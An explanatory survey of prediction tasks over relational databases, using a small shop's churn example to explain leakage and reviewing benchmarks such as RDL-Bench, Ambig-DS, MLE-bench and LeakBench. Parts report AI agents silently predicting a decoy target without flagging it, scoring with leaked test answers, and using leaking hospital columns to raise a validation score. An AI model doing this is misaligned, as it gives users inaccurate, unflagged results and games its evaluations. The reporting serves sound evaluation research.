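The shop's records run to the end of May, so an analyst can ask the question as if it were the evening of 30 April 2026 and then look up what happened. With 30 April as the cutoff date, the analyst can see orders 101 to 105 but not orders 106 and 107.

The analyst then defines the target, the exact event or quantity that a model will predict. Here the target is 1 if a customer places no order from 1 to 31 May, and 0 otherwise. The target's value for a customer is that customer's label. Ana ordered on 22 May, so her label is 0. Ben and Chloe placed no order in May, so theirs is 1. Dev placed his first order on 5 May. The analyst leaves him out because on 30 April he had no buying habit to give up.

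The model also needs features, which are values computed from past records. An obvious one for this question is the number of days since a customer's last order. For a cutoff in the past, one SQL query can compute the feature and the label together:

```sql
SELECT customer_id,
  DATE '2026-04-30' - MAX(order_date)
    FILTER (WHERE order_date <= '2026-04-30') AS days_since_last,
  CASE WHEN COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE order_date
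    BETWEEN '2026-05-01' AND '2026-05-31') = 0
    THEN 1 ELSE 0 END AS stopped
FROM orders
GROUP BY customer_id
HAVING MIN(order_date) <= '2026-04-30';
```

The last line removes Dev. The query works only because May is over. On 30 April it would have found no May orders and given every customer the label 1.

The table shows the result, with one extra column for the same feature computed a month later.

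| Customer | Label (1 = no order in May) | Days since last order, on 30 April | Days since last order, on 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| Ben | 1 | 52 | 83 |
| Chloe | 1 | 12 | 43 |

At the 30 April cutoff, the number of days since a customer's last order doesn't separate the labels. Chloe had ordered most recently and Ben least recently, and neither ordered in May, while Ana, between them, did. On 31 May the feature separates the labels perfectly, because anyone who ordered in May has at most 30 days since their last order and everyone else has at least 31. A model that used the 31 May value would be right about every customer in a test, but useless on 30 April, when nobody could have computed it.

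Leakage is the use, in building or testing a model, of information that would not be available when the prediction is made. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) repeats an earlier judgment that leakage is one of the ten worst mistakes in data mining, and mentions controversies over it in two public prediction contests.

Whether a value leaks depends on the cutoff. The numbers 9, 83 and 43 are legitimate features if the owner asks on 31 May who will stop buying in June.

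### Leaks that a date filter misses

Removing every row dated after the cutoff seems to be enough, but it depends on when the analyst does it. Suppose she first counts each customer's orders, attaches the count to every row, and then deletes the rows dated after 30 April. Ana's remaining rows still carry a count of 3, which includes her May order. The right count is 2. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which concerns predicting students' results from their activity in online course software, therefore requires the cut to come before any other calculation:

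*x*<sup>(*t*)</sup> = φ(*R*<sup>(≤*t*)</sup>),

where *R*<sup>(≤*t*)</sup> is the set of records available by the cutoff *t*, φ is a fixed calculation, and *x*<sup>(*t*)</sup> is the resulting set of features.

A filter also fails when someone has changed an old row. Order 103 is dated 20 March, so it passes, and its status is "refunded", but the shop's tables don't record when the refund took place. If Chloe returned the goods on 10 May, the order was still marked "paid" at the 30 April cutoff, and her total then was 80, not the 20 computed from today's table. Kocijan, Sunil and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictive Query Language* that they have found databases in practice with rows changed retroactively or added without a timestamp, and warn that training data built from them will contain wrong labels. Cleaning by hand usually helps, but it removes some useful data as a precaution.

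*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a forecasting benchmark for networks that change over time, gives every label two times: the moment the question applies to, and the earliest moment when all the events the label summarises have occurred. For the shop, a label with a cutoff of 15 April and a 31-day window is complete only on 16 May. It therefore wouldn't have been available to train a model that forecasts from 30 April, even though the cutoff had already passed.

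### Writing the task down

Kocijan and colleagues designed a small language, PQL, in which a user declares a prediction task and software builds the labels. They worked at Kumo.ai, a company that sold a predictive platform using it and is now part of NVIDIA. In PQL the shop's task would be:

```
PREDICT COUNT(orders.*, 0, 31, days) = 0
FOR EACH customers.customer_id
WHERE COUNT(orders.*, -INF, 0, days) > 0
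```

The first line defines the target as no orders in the 31 days after the cutoff. The second makes a prediction for each customer, and the third keeps only customers with an earlier order. The query contains no calendar date, so the software can apply it at many cutoffs. It steps back through the records, usually by the length of one window so that no two windows overlap, and at each step computes labels from what came after. For the shop, this produces a training table:

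| Customer | Cutoff | Days since last order | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 March | 28 | 0 |
| Ben | 30 March | 21 | 1 |
| Chloe | 30 March | 10 | 0 |
| Ana | 30 April | 19 | 0 |
| Ben | 30 April | 52 | 1 |
| Chloe | 30 April | 12 | 1 |

For the June prediction, the same query runs as of 31 May for all four customers, including Dev, and leaves the label blank. A model would train on the six labeled rows and predict the labels for the four new ones.

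Each part of the query is a decision about the business. With a cutoff of 11 April, the 31-day window ends on 12 May, so the query labels Ana as stopped, although she ordered again on 22 May. Her orders come about 40 days apart, so 31 days is too short to tell whether she has left. A 60-day window would suit her better, but the owner would have to wait two months for each label. The query also determines which customers to make predictions for. By 31 May, Ben hadn't ordered for 83 days, and the owner may think he has already stopped. Replacing `-INF` with `-60` would drop him from the June predictions.

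A precisely defined target can still be the wrong one. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

PQL makes these decisions visible and keeps the time windows apart, which removes some opportunities for error. Kocijan and colleagues argue that analysts who write label code by hand make mistakes that are hard to spot. Their experiments measure how much faster PQL builds the tables (up to 40 times in one setting) but not how many mistakes it prevents, so the argument that it improves accuracy is based on its design.

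### RDL-Bench: recorded and future questions together

Cheng and Luo built RDL-Bench to test both kinds of question over the same databases. The correct answer to a descriptive question comes from a query on the records visible at the cutoff, while the answer to a predictive question comes from later records. In the shop example, the answer to "Who hasn't ordered in the 31 days up to 30 April?" is Ben, based on orders 101 to 105. The answer to "Who won't order in the 31 days after 30 April?" is Ben and Chloe, based on orders 106 and 107 and counting only customers known at the cutoff.

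The benchmark has 4,040 questions, of which 3,081 are about recorded data and 959 are predictive. The questions use seven real databases, covering an online marketplace, a bank, college basketball, hepatitis patients, airline flights, a question-and-answer website and police shootings in Dallas. The smallest has 812 rows and the largest about 1.1 million. The hepatitis database has no timestamps, so it has no predictive questions.

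#### How Cheng and Luo made the questions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions from each database's schema and a statistical profile of its contents. For a question about recorded data, it also wrote a SQL query to produce the answer. For a predictive question, it had to supply a cutoff, the period of history to look at, the length of the future window, and a query that computes the label only from later records. The question had to be only about the future, with a yes-or-no or numeric answer.

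Software then checked that the queries ran, that the stored answers matched and that no predictive question used records from the wrong side of its cutoff. One database researcher read every item for vague wording, faulty joins, leaks and trivial answers, and 382 items were revised or removed as a result. A single reader probably missed some problems, as the first expert did when Zhu and Choi corrected BIRD's training data.

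#### Questions about recorded data

Each answer type has its own measure, such as exact match for a single value, and Cheng and Luo average the scores over the seven databases. In their text, they report a best result of 0.49, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing SQL from the schema. Their results table, however, lists 0.53 for CHESS, a text-to-SQL system that uses several cooperating agents, and 0.51 for XiYanSQL-32B, a model trained to write SQL. The table is more reliable, since its seven scores for CHESS average 0.53. The text also states that these two systems ran on only four databases, so it was probably written before the last runs.

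Those scores are low compared with the 82.4% that the best system reached on BIRD in September. Claude's queries nearly always ran, but only 52.1% of those that ran returned exactly the stored answer. Every system that Cheng and Luo broke down by answer type scored between 0.01 and 0.05 out of 1 on answers in the form of a ranking. Sorting rows is a basic SQL operation that these models perform well elsewhere, so the low ranking scores may be due more to a mismatch in answer format than to an inability to rank.

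#### Yes/no and numeric predictions

For the predictive questions, Cheng and Luo compared language models with models trained on the database's history. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and needs a table of features, which the researchers' software computed from counts, averages and dates. RelGNN and StructOpt-RDL, which is Cheng and Luo's own method, treat the database as a network in which each row is a node and each foreign key a link. The results table gives averages over the six databases with timestamps. Numeric error is scaled to the size of the true values, and lower is better.

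| System | What it received | Yes/no accuracy | Numeric error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Schema and summary statistics | 0.71 | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same, plus some linked records | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema and summary statistics | 0.57 | 9.23 |
| XGBoost | Features from past records | 0.60 | 2.54 |
| RelGNN | The database as a network | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| StructOpt-RDL | The database as a network | 0.77 | 0.78 |

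Claude came close to the best trained models on yes/no questions but was far behind them on numbers. Cheng and Luo conclude that yes/no questions make language models seem to understand relational data better than they do, since a model can often guess the likelier answer from summary statistics. That explanation is plausible, but accuracy alone can't confirm it. In the shop, two of the three customers stopped, so a system that always predicted that a customer would stop would be right 67% of the time. Without the same baseline for each database, a reader can't tell whether an accuracy of 0.71 is good or poor.

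The numeric averages depend heavily on a few extreme results. Claude's error was 11.07 on the basketball data and between 0.66 and 1.43 everywhere else. XGBoost's was 11.31 on the airline data. Without the airline data, XGBoost averages 0.78, the same as StructOpt-RDL, and RelGNN averages 0.74, so the network models' advantage over ordinary decision trees comes almost entirely from that database. The trained models still beat Claude, which averages 1.03 without the basketball data.

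These results are weak evidence about data agents. The language models saw only a summary or a handful of records and had to answer immediately, without querying the history, computing features or training a model. An analyst under the same restrictions would also do badly at predicting exact numbers. The agent in *RelAgent* (2026) works more like an analyst. It explores the database with SQL and writes a set of queries whose outputs become a model's features, using only records from strictly before each cutoff.

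#### Recognising a question about the future

RDL-Bench also tests whether a language model can tell which kind of question it has received. The model reads the question and schema, then sends the question to either a text-to-SQL system or a trained predictive model. Cheng and Luo kept those systems fixed, so differences in the final scores come from the routing.

| Router | Chose the right kind | Score on recorded data | Accuracy on yes/no predictions |
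|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The small Llama model did worse than chance, although it was fairly good at naming the tables a question involved. Its score of 0.03 on questions about recorded data suggests that it sent nearly all of them to the predictive model. Random choice is a weak comparison, however, because about 76% of the questions concern recorded data, and a router that always chose text-to-SQL would get those right.

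The larger models have nearly solved this version of the problem, but the questions probably made it easier than it is in practice. The instructions for predictive questions required them to ask about the future, so the wording usually shows which kind of question it is. A shop owner might instead ask "Which customers are we losing?", which could be a request for a list of people who haven't ordered lately or for a forecast.

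After recognising that a question is predictive, an agent still has to define the prediction task. A person who asks "Which customers will stop buying?" does not specify exactly which customers to predict for, the time window or the rule for computing labels. RDL-Bench supplied these parts of the definition to the trained models. RelBench, an established collection of prediction tasks over relational databases, also supplies them.

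### When the request doesn't identify the target

In *Ambig-DS* (2026), Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk made the target ambiguous in 51 prediction tasks from an existing benchmark to test how agents would respond. One task originally asked agents to predict a column called `count`, the number of bicycles hired. The researchers renamed the column `val_1`, added a decoy called `val_2`, and changed the request to "predict value". The decoy had the same values as the true target in a different order, and was usually about as easy to predict. Nothing in the data identified the right column, so the sensible response was to ask or at least point out the problem.

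Five agents, each based on a different model, tried the tasks twice, once without being able to ask questions and once with permission to ask a truthful assistant one short question. The table gives the share of tasks in which each agent submitted predictions for the decoy.

| Model | Couldn't ask | Could ask one question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% |
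| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% |

An agent choosing at random would pick the decoy about half the time, so the left-hand figures are less alarming than they look. It is more worrying that at most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that would have let a user correct it, even where the agent's working notes acknowledged the ambiguity. The files were valid and the models trained normally, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had predicted the wrong thing.

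Letting agents ask questions fixed most of this, and the best agent judged well when to ask. Under instructions that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. But under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked when Stoisser and colleagues left the target clear and removed the measure of success instead.

Real requests differ from these tasks in two ways. Column names in real databases usually offer some clue, which makes the choice easier. But the shop has no column for "stopped buying", so an agent has to construct the target and can make more kinds of mistakes than choosing the wrong one of two columns.

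### When past decisions changed the outcomes

Suppose the shop had sent Ben a voucher in late April because he hadn't ordered for weeks, and he used it in May. His label would be 0. A model trained on such records would learn that customers who have been away for seven weeks tend to come back. Seeing a low predicted risk for the next such customer, the owner wouldn't send a voucher, and the customer would leave.

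Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency. The records contain outcomes under the decisions that people made, while the owner needs to know what would happen if she did nothing. With *X* for the features, *Y* for the recorded outcome and *Y*(0) for the outcome without a voucher, the recorded average is E[*Y* | *X*] and the one she wants is E[*Y*(0) | *X*]. One remedy is to train only on customers who received no voucher:

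E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0],

where *T* = 0 means no voucher. The equation holds if, among customers with the same features, the choice of who received one had nothing to do with who would have come back anyway. It also requires some customers of every relevant type to have gone without. If the owner sent vouchers to everyone who had been away for 45 days, the data can't show what such customers do when left alone.

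Zhang and Coston tested whether language models asked to build a predictive model would estimate the outcome without intervention. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code in three settings: screening calls about children at risk, enrolling patients in a care programme, and enrolling jobseekers in training. The models received a description of the data and ten example rows, and each made 30 attempts at every version of the request. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the code without anyone running it. In a check of 105 responses from newer models, its judgement matched one researcher's on 104.

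The table gives the share of responses whose code used a suitable procedure. The older group includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newer group consists of five models available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Information in the request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description only | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
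| General description only | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of how decisions affect outcomes and when people will use the predictions | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| The same plain account | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can clearly use the method, but they usually didn't unless they were given a few sentences about the setting. The high score on the employment dataset may reflect familiarity, because researchers who study cause and effect have analysed it for decades and their work was probably in the models' training data.

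Many responses from the newer models described the problem and then ignored it in the code. With only a general description, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses and 40% of healthcare responses. Most of the child-welfare responses did warn that the predictions reflected past decisions, so a careful reader could have caught the problem, but readers may not be that careful. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's preference in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure and population to use, although the experimenters had assigned those preferences at random.

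PQL's `ASSUMING` clause can apply the remedy by limiting the training examples to cases where a given condition held, such as customers who received no voucher during the window. Kocijan and colleagues suggest using the clause to estimate the effect of a notification by comparing predictions with and without it. That comparison needs the same assumption about who received the notification, which the software can't check.

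### Marking the definition itself

*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Adobe, presents a method for scoring the definition of a prediction task, whereas most benchmarks of predictive work score the finished predictions. The group applied it to an agent that reads a business request, finds the relevant datasets and constructs the features and target for a model. To test the method, they built an artificial customer database covering retail, finance and healthcare, and planted misleading datasets in it, including some with the right columns but only two weeks of history.

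Each test has a short program that returns the reference answer when the test runs. A model judge breaks the answer and the agent's response into single claims and pairs up the ones that agree. If the response has *r* claims, the reference has *g* and *m* of them match, then

precision = *m* / *r*, recall = *m* / *g*, accuracy = *m* / (*g* + *r* − *m*).

In the worked example, a risk committee wants a model that flags credit card accounts showing early signs of default. The table compares the reference definition with the agent's.

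| Part of the definition | Reference | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Yes/no prediction | Yes/no prediction |
| Target | A failed payment within 30 days after the cutoff | More than 85% of the credit limit in use, or a "missed payment" transaction |
| History for features | 90 days before the cutoff | Not stated |
| Datasets | The six-month financial set | A different financial set |
| Column to exclude | `lastPaymentFailedAt` | Not mentioned |

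The agent's target has no time window. High credit use is a present condition that a query could look up, so the agent turned a question about the future into a descriptive one. It also relied on a transaction type that doesn't exist in the database.

The column `lastPaymentFailedAt` holds the date of a customer's most recent failed payment. A forecast made in April could use a failure in March as a feature, but a failure in May would overwrite the March date and reveal the outcome. The shop's `status` column has a similar problem with late refunds.

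The judge counted about 14 claims in the response, 12 in the reference and 5 matches, for a precision of 0.36, a recall of 0.42 and an accuracy of 0.24. Multiplying the accuracy by nine, to fit the scale that Tamhane and colleagues use, gives 2.1. The judge also gave 8.5 for tone, 8.0 for clarity and 7.5 for conciseness, and the overall score was 5.1 out of 9. A polite, clear answer with the wrong target therefore received more than half the maximum score, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether the definition is usable.

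Three experts rated the agent's responses to 55 requests, and Tamhane and colleagues could compare 53 of them with the judge's verdicts. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.43 when the judge had the reference program, 0.33 when it had the same reference written out in English, and −0.38 when it had to devise its own standard. Even 0.43 is only moderate agreement. The 55 requests tested only two parts of the definition, the goal and the datasets. The study doesn't establish how reliably the judge marks the time windows and the leaking column, which appear in the worked example.

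The reference definition in the example also appears to contain a mistake. It sets each customer's cutoff at the latest timestamp in that customer's records, then looks for a failed payment in the next 30 days. If the latest timestamp covers all of a customer's events, no event can follow it, and every label is 0. In the shop example, the same rule would put Ana's cutoff at 22 May, the day of her last order, and would label every customer as having stopped. A fixed date such as 30 April avoids this. An agent that copied the faulty rule would receive full credit, because the judge compares claims with the reference and never builds the training table. Building the table would show that it contained no defaults to learn from.

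## Building and checking the predictive model

The shop's owner now has a defined task, which is to predict whether each existing customer will go 31 days without ordering. She also has six labeled rows to learn from, three with a cutoff of 30 March and three with a cutoff of 30 April. Getting from there to a model she can use takes seven more steps:

1. Clean the data, for example by removing duplicate orders and deciding what to do about missing values.
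2. Build features from the records before each cutoff, such as the number of days since a customer's last order.
3. Split the rows by time, so that the model learns from earlier cutoffs and faces later ones in testing.
4. Fit the model, which means finding the settings that best reproduce the labels in the training rows.
5. Choose between candidate models by comparing them on later rows, known as validation data.
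6. Estimate the chosen model's error on test data, which played no part in fitting or choosing.
7. Watch for change once the model is in use, because customers' habits and the shop's own decisions can make old patterns unreliable.

A six-row example shows why steps 5 and 6 need different data. Suppose the owner considers two rules. The 20-day rule predicts that a customer will stop if their last order was more than 20 days ago, and the optimistic rule predicts that nobody will stop. On the March rows, each rule is right about two of the three customers. On the April rows, the 20-day rule is right about Ana and Ben, while the optimistic rule is right only about Ana, so the owner picks the 20-day rule.

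She can't claim that her rule is right two thirds of the time, because she picked it for doing well on those rows. If she had tried enough rules, one would have matched all three April labels by luck. She can't estimate the rule's accuracy fairly until she has June's orders, and even then four customers are far too few.

Benchmarks for predictive modeling leave some of these steps to the agent and supply the rest. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on past machine learning competitions, while in *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) a simulated user directs the analysis. PredictiQ, from *Large Language Models for Predictive Analysis* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), requires an explanation and a program in a single reply. *RelAgent* uses RelBench, a collection of prediction tasks over linked tables. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits models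 that predict deaths in hospital, and *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mixes modeling with many other data tasks.

| Step | MLE-bench | IDA-Bench | PredictiQ | RelAgent on RelBench | LeakBench | AgenticDataBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | Agent | Agent, as the user directs | Agent | Agent, within its queries | Supplied | Agent |
| Build features | Agent | Agent, as the user directs | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
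| Split the data | Test set supplied | Test set supplied | Agent | Supplied | Supplied | Depends on the task |
| Fit the model | Agent | Agent | Agent | Software | Software | Agent |
| Choose a model | Agent | Agent, as the user directs | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Estimate the error | Benchmark, on hidden outcomes | Benchmark, on hidden outcomes | Not checked | Benchmark, on later outcomes | Agent picks the method and an audit checks it | Benchmark, against an answer key |
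| Watch for change | No | No | No | No | No | In one of 15 domains |

### Competitions with the target and metric supplied

According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), a Kaggle competition gives entrants a description of the task, the data, the measure of success and the format for their predictions. Entrants therefore don't have to decide what to predict or how to judge the result. In one competition, for example, the task is to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule.

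MLE-bench contains 75 of these competitions, which engineers picked from 586 candidates. Kaggle doesn't release the answers to its test sets, so the benchmark divides each public training set into a new training set and a hidden test set. An agent works alone for up to 24 hours and submits a file of predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one on the competition's original leaderboard. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a bronze requires a score in the top 10%. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. The comparison with people is approximate, because the entrants' scores come from Kaggle's test set and the agent's come from the new one.

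According to *MLEvolve* (2026), which presents one of the highest-scoring agents, 22 of the competitions would take an experienced engineer under two hours, 38 two to ten hours, and 15 longer. The table gives medal rates from the leaderboard on the project's GitHub page, *mle bench*, as of April 2026.

| System | Date | Under 2 hours | 2 to 10 hours | Over 10 hours | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
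| AIDE with o1-preview | October 2024 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| Thesis with GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 65.2% | 45.6% | 31.1% | 48.4% |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Disarray with four models | February 2026 | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

The page flags Disarray's score because its developers disclosed that the agent used leaked test answers. It also lists four competitions whose files reveal the answers. In one, the agent has to predict whether a Reddit user who asks for a free pizza will get one, and a column holds the giver's username, if known. If Disarray had failed all four, it would still have scored about 72%, so the listed leaks explain only part of its lead. But the flags depend on what developers report, and an agent without a flag may have won medals in the same competitions. The maintainers have postponed repairs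 until a second version of the benchmark, to avoid invalidating existing scores.

Later results are hard to add to this table. *Praxist* (August 2026) reports a new agent's results on all 75 competitions but does not compare them with the leaderboard, because leaderboard entries average several runs made under different conditions. *MLExpert* (October 2026) covers only the 22 easiest competitions, and its results vary with the harness. Nex-N2.5-mini, a small open model, won medals in 47.0% of attempts with the developers' own harness and 36.4% with Claude Code. Ornith-1.5, a model of the same size, rose from 39.4% to 47.0% with the same switch. Each change amounts to only about two competitions, but together they reversed the models' order.

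A high medal rate is also weak evidence of how well an agent would model a shop's linked tables. The project page classes only four of the 22 easiest competitions as tabular, and most of the others involve images, sound or text. The modeling half of DSBench, an older benchmark built from public competitions, has the same format. Its tasks are small, averaging 11.1 MB of data by Sun and colleagues' count, compared with 493.4 MB in AgenticDataBench.

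#### Following an analyst's instructions

IDA-Bench does even more of the work for the system being tested. Li and colleagues started with 15,108 notebooks (documents that combine code with notes) uploaded to Kaggle in the 90 days before 1 May 2025. Software filtered out the simple and unusable ones, and people reviewed the best 100 and kept 25. A language model then extracted the decisions in each notebook, such as which outliers its author had removed, an average of about eight per task.

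Another language model plays an analyst who knows these decisions and passes them to the agent one step at a time. The agent writes the code, trains a model and submits predictions for a hidden part of the data. It succeeds if its predictions score at least as well as the original notebook's.

In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each succeeded on 10 of the 25 tasks (40%). OpenAI's o3 succeeded on one, mainly because only 12% of its runs produced a valid file. Several failures came from how the models handled the conversation. Claude 3.7 often went beyond its instructions and so missed information the user would have given it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for confirmation so often that routine cleaning could take 30 exchanges.

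These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the success rule would be a problem for any agent. An agent that repeated every step could fail because random variation in training left its score slightly below the notebook's, while one that ignored the user's advice and found a better model would pass. A success rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent is good at following instructions or at building models.

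### Code that runs and predictions that nobody checks

PredictiQ has 1,130 questions about 44 public datasets in eight fields, including economics, healthcare and traffic. Data science experts wrote the questions. Some ask for a future trend, and others ask for an unnoticed pattern in the data. A model receives the question, a summary of the columns and the data itself. It replies once, explaining its method and providing a program to carry it out.

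Each reply gets a mark from 0 to 4 on seven aspects:

| Part of the reply | Aspects | Who marks it | o3-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Relevance, depth | Model judge | 6.54 of 8 |
| Usefulness of the code | Usefulness | Model judge | 3.53 of 4 |
| Functional correctness | Share of programs that run | People, by running them | 3.48 of 4 |
| Match between explanation and code | Accuracy, coverage, clarity | Model judge | 10.56 of 12 |

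OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest total in 2025, 24.11 out of 28. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time on average, so its marks probably reflect what an expert reader would think of a reply. But the marks don't measure whether the predictions were accurate, because nobody compared them with what happened. Even "functional correctness" only means that the program finishes without an error. o3-mini's programs did so in 87% of cases, which gives a score of 3.48 out of 4.

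A program could predict which of the shop's customers will stop buying in May from the number of days since each customer's last order, measured on 31 May. That figure already reflects May's orders, so the prediction is faulty, but the program would run without errors and get full marks for correctness. A clear description of it would also earn the 12 of 28 points given for a description that matches the code.

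Chen and colleagues examined the programs and found that 51% of o3-mini's code and 66% of GPT-4o's did no cleaning or filtering, yet GPT-4o still scored 22.43 out of 28. The total score therefore better reflects how convincing an analysis looks than whether anyone should act on it.

### Prediction over linked tables

RelBench comes closest to the shop's problem. Its first version has 12 yes/no tasks and nine numerical ones over seven databases. The tasks include predicting whether a shopper will stop buying, whether a Formula 1 driver will fail to finish a race, and how much a product will sell. Each row of a task contains the subject of the prediction, the time of the prediction and the outcome. RelBench splits the rows by time into training, validation and test sets, so it scores models on later outcomes than those they were trained on.

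The usual measure for the yes/no tasks is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the shop's 30 April cutoff, it had been 52 days since Ben's last order, 19 since Ana's and 12 since Chloe's. Ben and Chloe stopped buying, and Ana didn't. Ranking customers by days puts Ben above Ana but Chloe below her, so one of the two pairs is in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5. With the leaked values from 31 May, both pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1.

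*RelAgent* searches for a model as well as for SQL features. Its language model, GPT-5.2 in the main test, works in a loop:

1. It writes a set of feature queries and selects one of seven kinds of decision-tree model.
2. Software computes the features, fits the model on the training rows and returns its score on the validation rows.
3. The agent can query a record of every past attempt, including individual predictions, to see where a model went wrong before it tries again.

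The whole search runs five times, and the version with the best validation score is tested. Predictions then need only the SQL queries and the fitted model, with no further calls to the language model. The table gives average AUROC on the 12 yes/no tasks, multiplied by 100.

| System | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| KumoRFM-v2, a proprietary model pretrained for relational data | 79.6 |
| RelAgent | 78.4 |
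| RelGNN, a network model trained for each task | 78.1 |
| Features designed by people, with a decision-tree model | 75.6 |
| RelAgent with the names of tables and columns hidden | 74.4 |
| RelAgent without feedback from validation | 66.9 |
| A decision-tree model on the raw table | 63.7 |

The drop of more than 11 points without validation feedback suggests that the agent gained more from testing its ideas than from starting with good ones. Features that involve time mattered most. Removing them on three tasks lowered AUROC by 2.7 to 8.9 points, more than limiting the agent to directly linked tables did.

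Hiding the names lowered the score by about four points. The researchers think meaningful names lead the agent to features such as recency, while with coded names it falls back on generic counts. But names could also help a model recall a solution it has seen before. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that privacy keeps most real databases from being public, and that people have already published solutions to the few available ones. Those solutions may be in the models' training data, as Spider's questions may be, and an agent could also find them online. The hidden-name test can't separate the two explanations, although a score of 74.4 without names shows that recall doesn't explain all of the agent's performance.

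Xu and colleagues develop a rival approach, which condenses the linked tables with fixed formulas and passes the result to a general model for single tables. That model was pretrained without any relational data, so it can't have memorized the benchmark. They also report that a single prompt to a coding agent brought their system level with *RelAgent*. They add that many papers report results only on the first version of RelBench, and that a design tuned to those tasks may not work as well elsewhere. *RelAgent* was also tested on other collections, though all of these databases are public. On average, it beat KumoRFM-v2 on the second version of RelBench (87.3 to 85.9) and on a separate benchmark, 4DBInfer (81.4 to 80.0).

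### When a better score means a worse model

An agent that searches for the highest validation score will use any column that raises it, including one that nobody could fill in at the time of the prediction. Bao and colleagues built LeakBench to measure how often this happens in medicine. The task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Agents pick the features, the type of model and the way to evaluate it, and an audit program then checks their choices in five areas:

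| Area | What a sound model needs | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | No patient in both training and test data, and no feature from after the prediction time | Fatal |
| Calibration | Predicted risks that match actual rates, so that about 5% of patients with a 5% risk die | Major |
| Results by hospital | A separate result for each hospital as well as an overall one | Major |
| Unfamiliar cases | A plan for patients whose diagnosis codes never appeared in training | Minor |
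| Net benefit | More good than harm when doctors act on the predictions | Minor |

There are six checks, two for leakage and one for each of the other areas. Bao and colleagues report the results separately because a combined score would be another number for agents to optimize.

The net benefit check uses a standard formula,

NB = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*),

where *N* is the number of patients, *p* is the risk at which a doctor would step up care, and TP and FP count the correct and false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, a false alarm costs 1/19 as much as a correct alarm gains. A model passes if it does better than treating everyone and better than treating no one at every threshold from 2% to 10%.

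#### What the agents chose

The data include columns whose values are known only after admission, such as length of stay, procedures and complications. Bao and colleagues gave agents two versions of the same invented task. In both, the goal was the highest AUROC, but only the second specified that the prediction would be made at admission and that the agent could use no later information. Each agent ran ten times on each version.

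| Model | Month of test | Runs with leakage, no time stated | Runs with leakage, time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2026 | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | August 2026 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in either version, but Bao and colleagues tested it in a chat rather than in the same repeated runs. The results for the older models are also less certain because the full records of those runs are missing.

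The first version of the task never specified a prediction time, so the agents weren't breaking a rule. Still, only one reading makes sense, because by the time a hospital knows how long a patient stayed, it also knows whether the patient survived. One sentence fixed the problem for the two newest models in the table. Zhang and Coston found much the same when they gave recent models a plain account of how past decisions had affected outcomes.

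Maximizing the validation score encourages the use of leaking columns, with or without a language model. A simple program that adds whichever column most improves that score picked every leaking column in all ten of its runs. It did so again when Bao and colleagues replaced AUROC with AUPRC.

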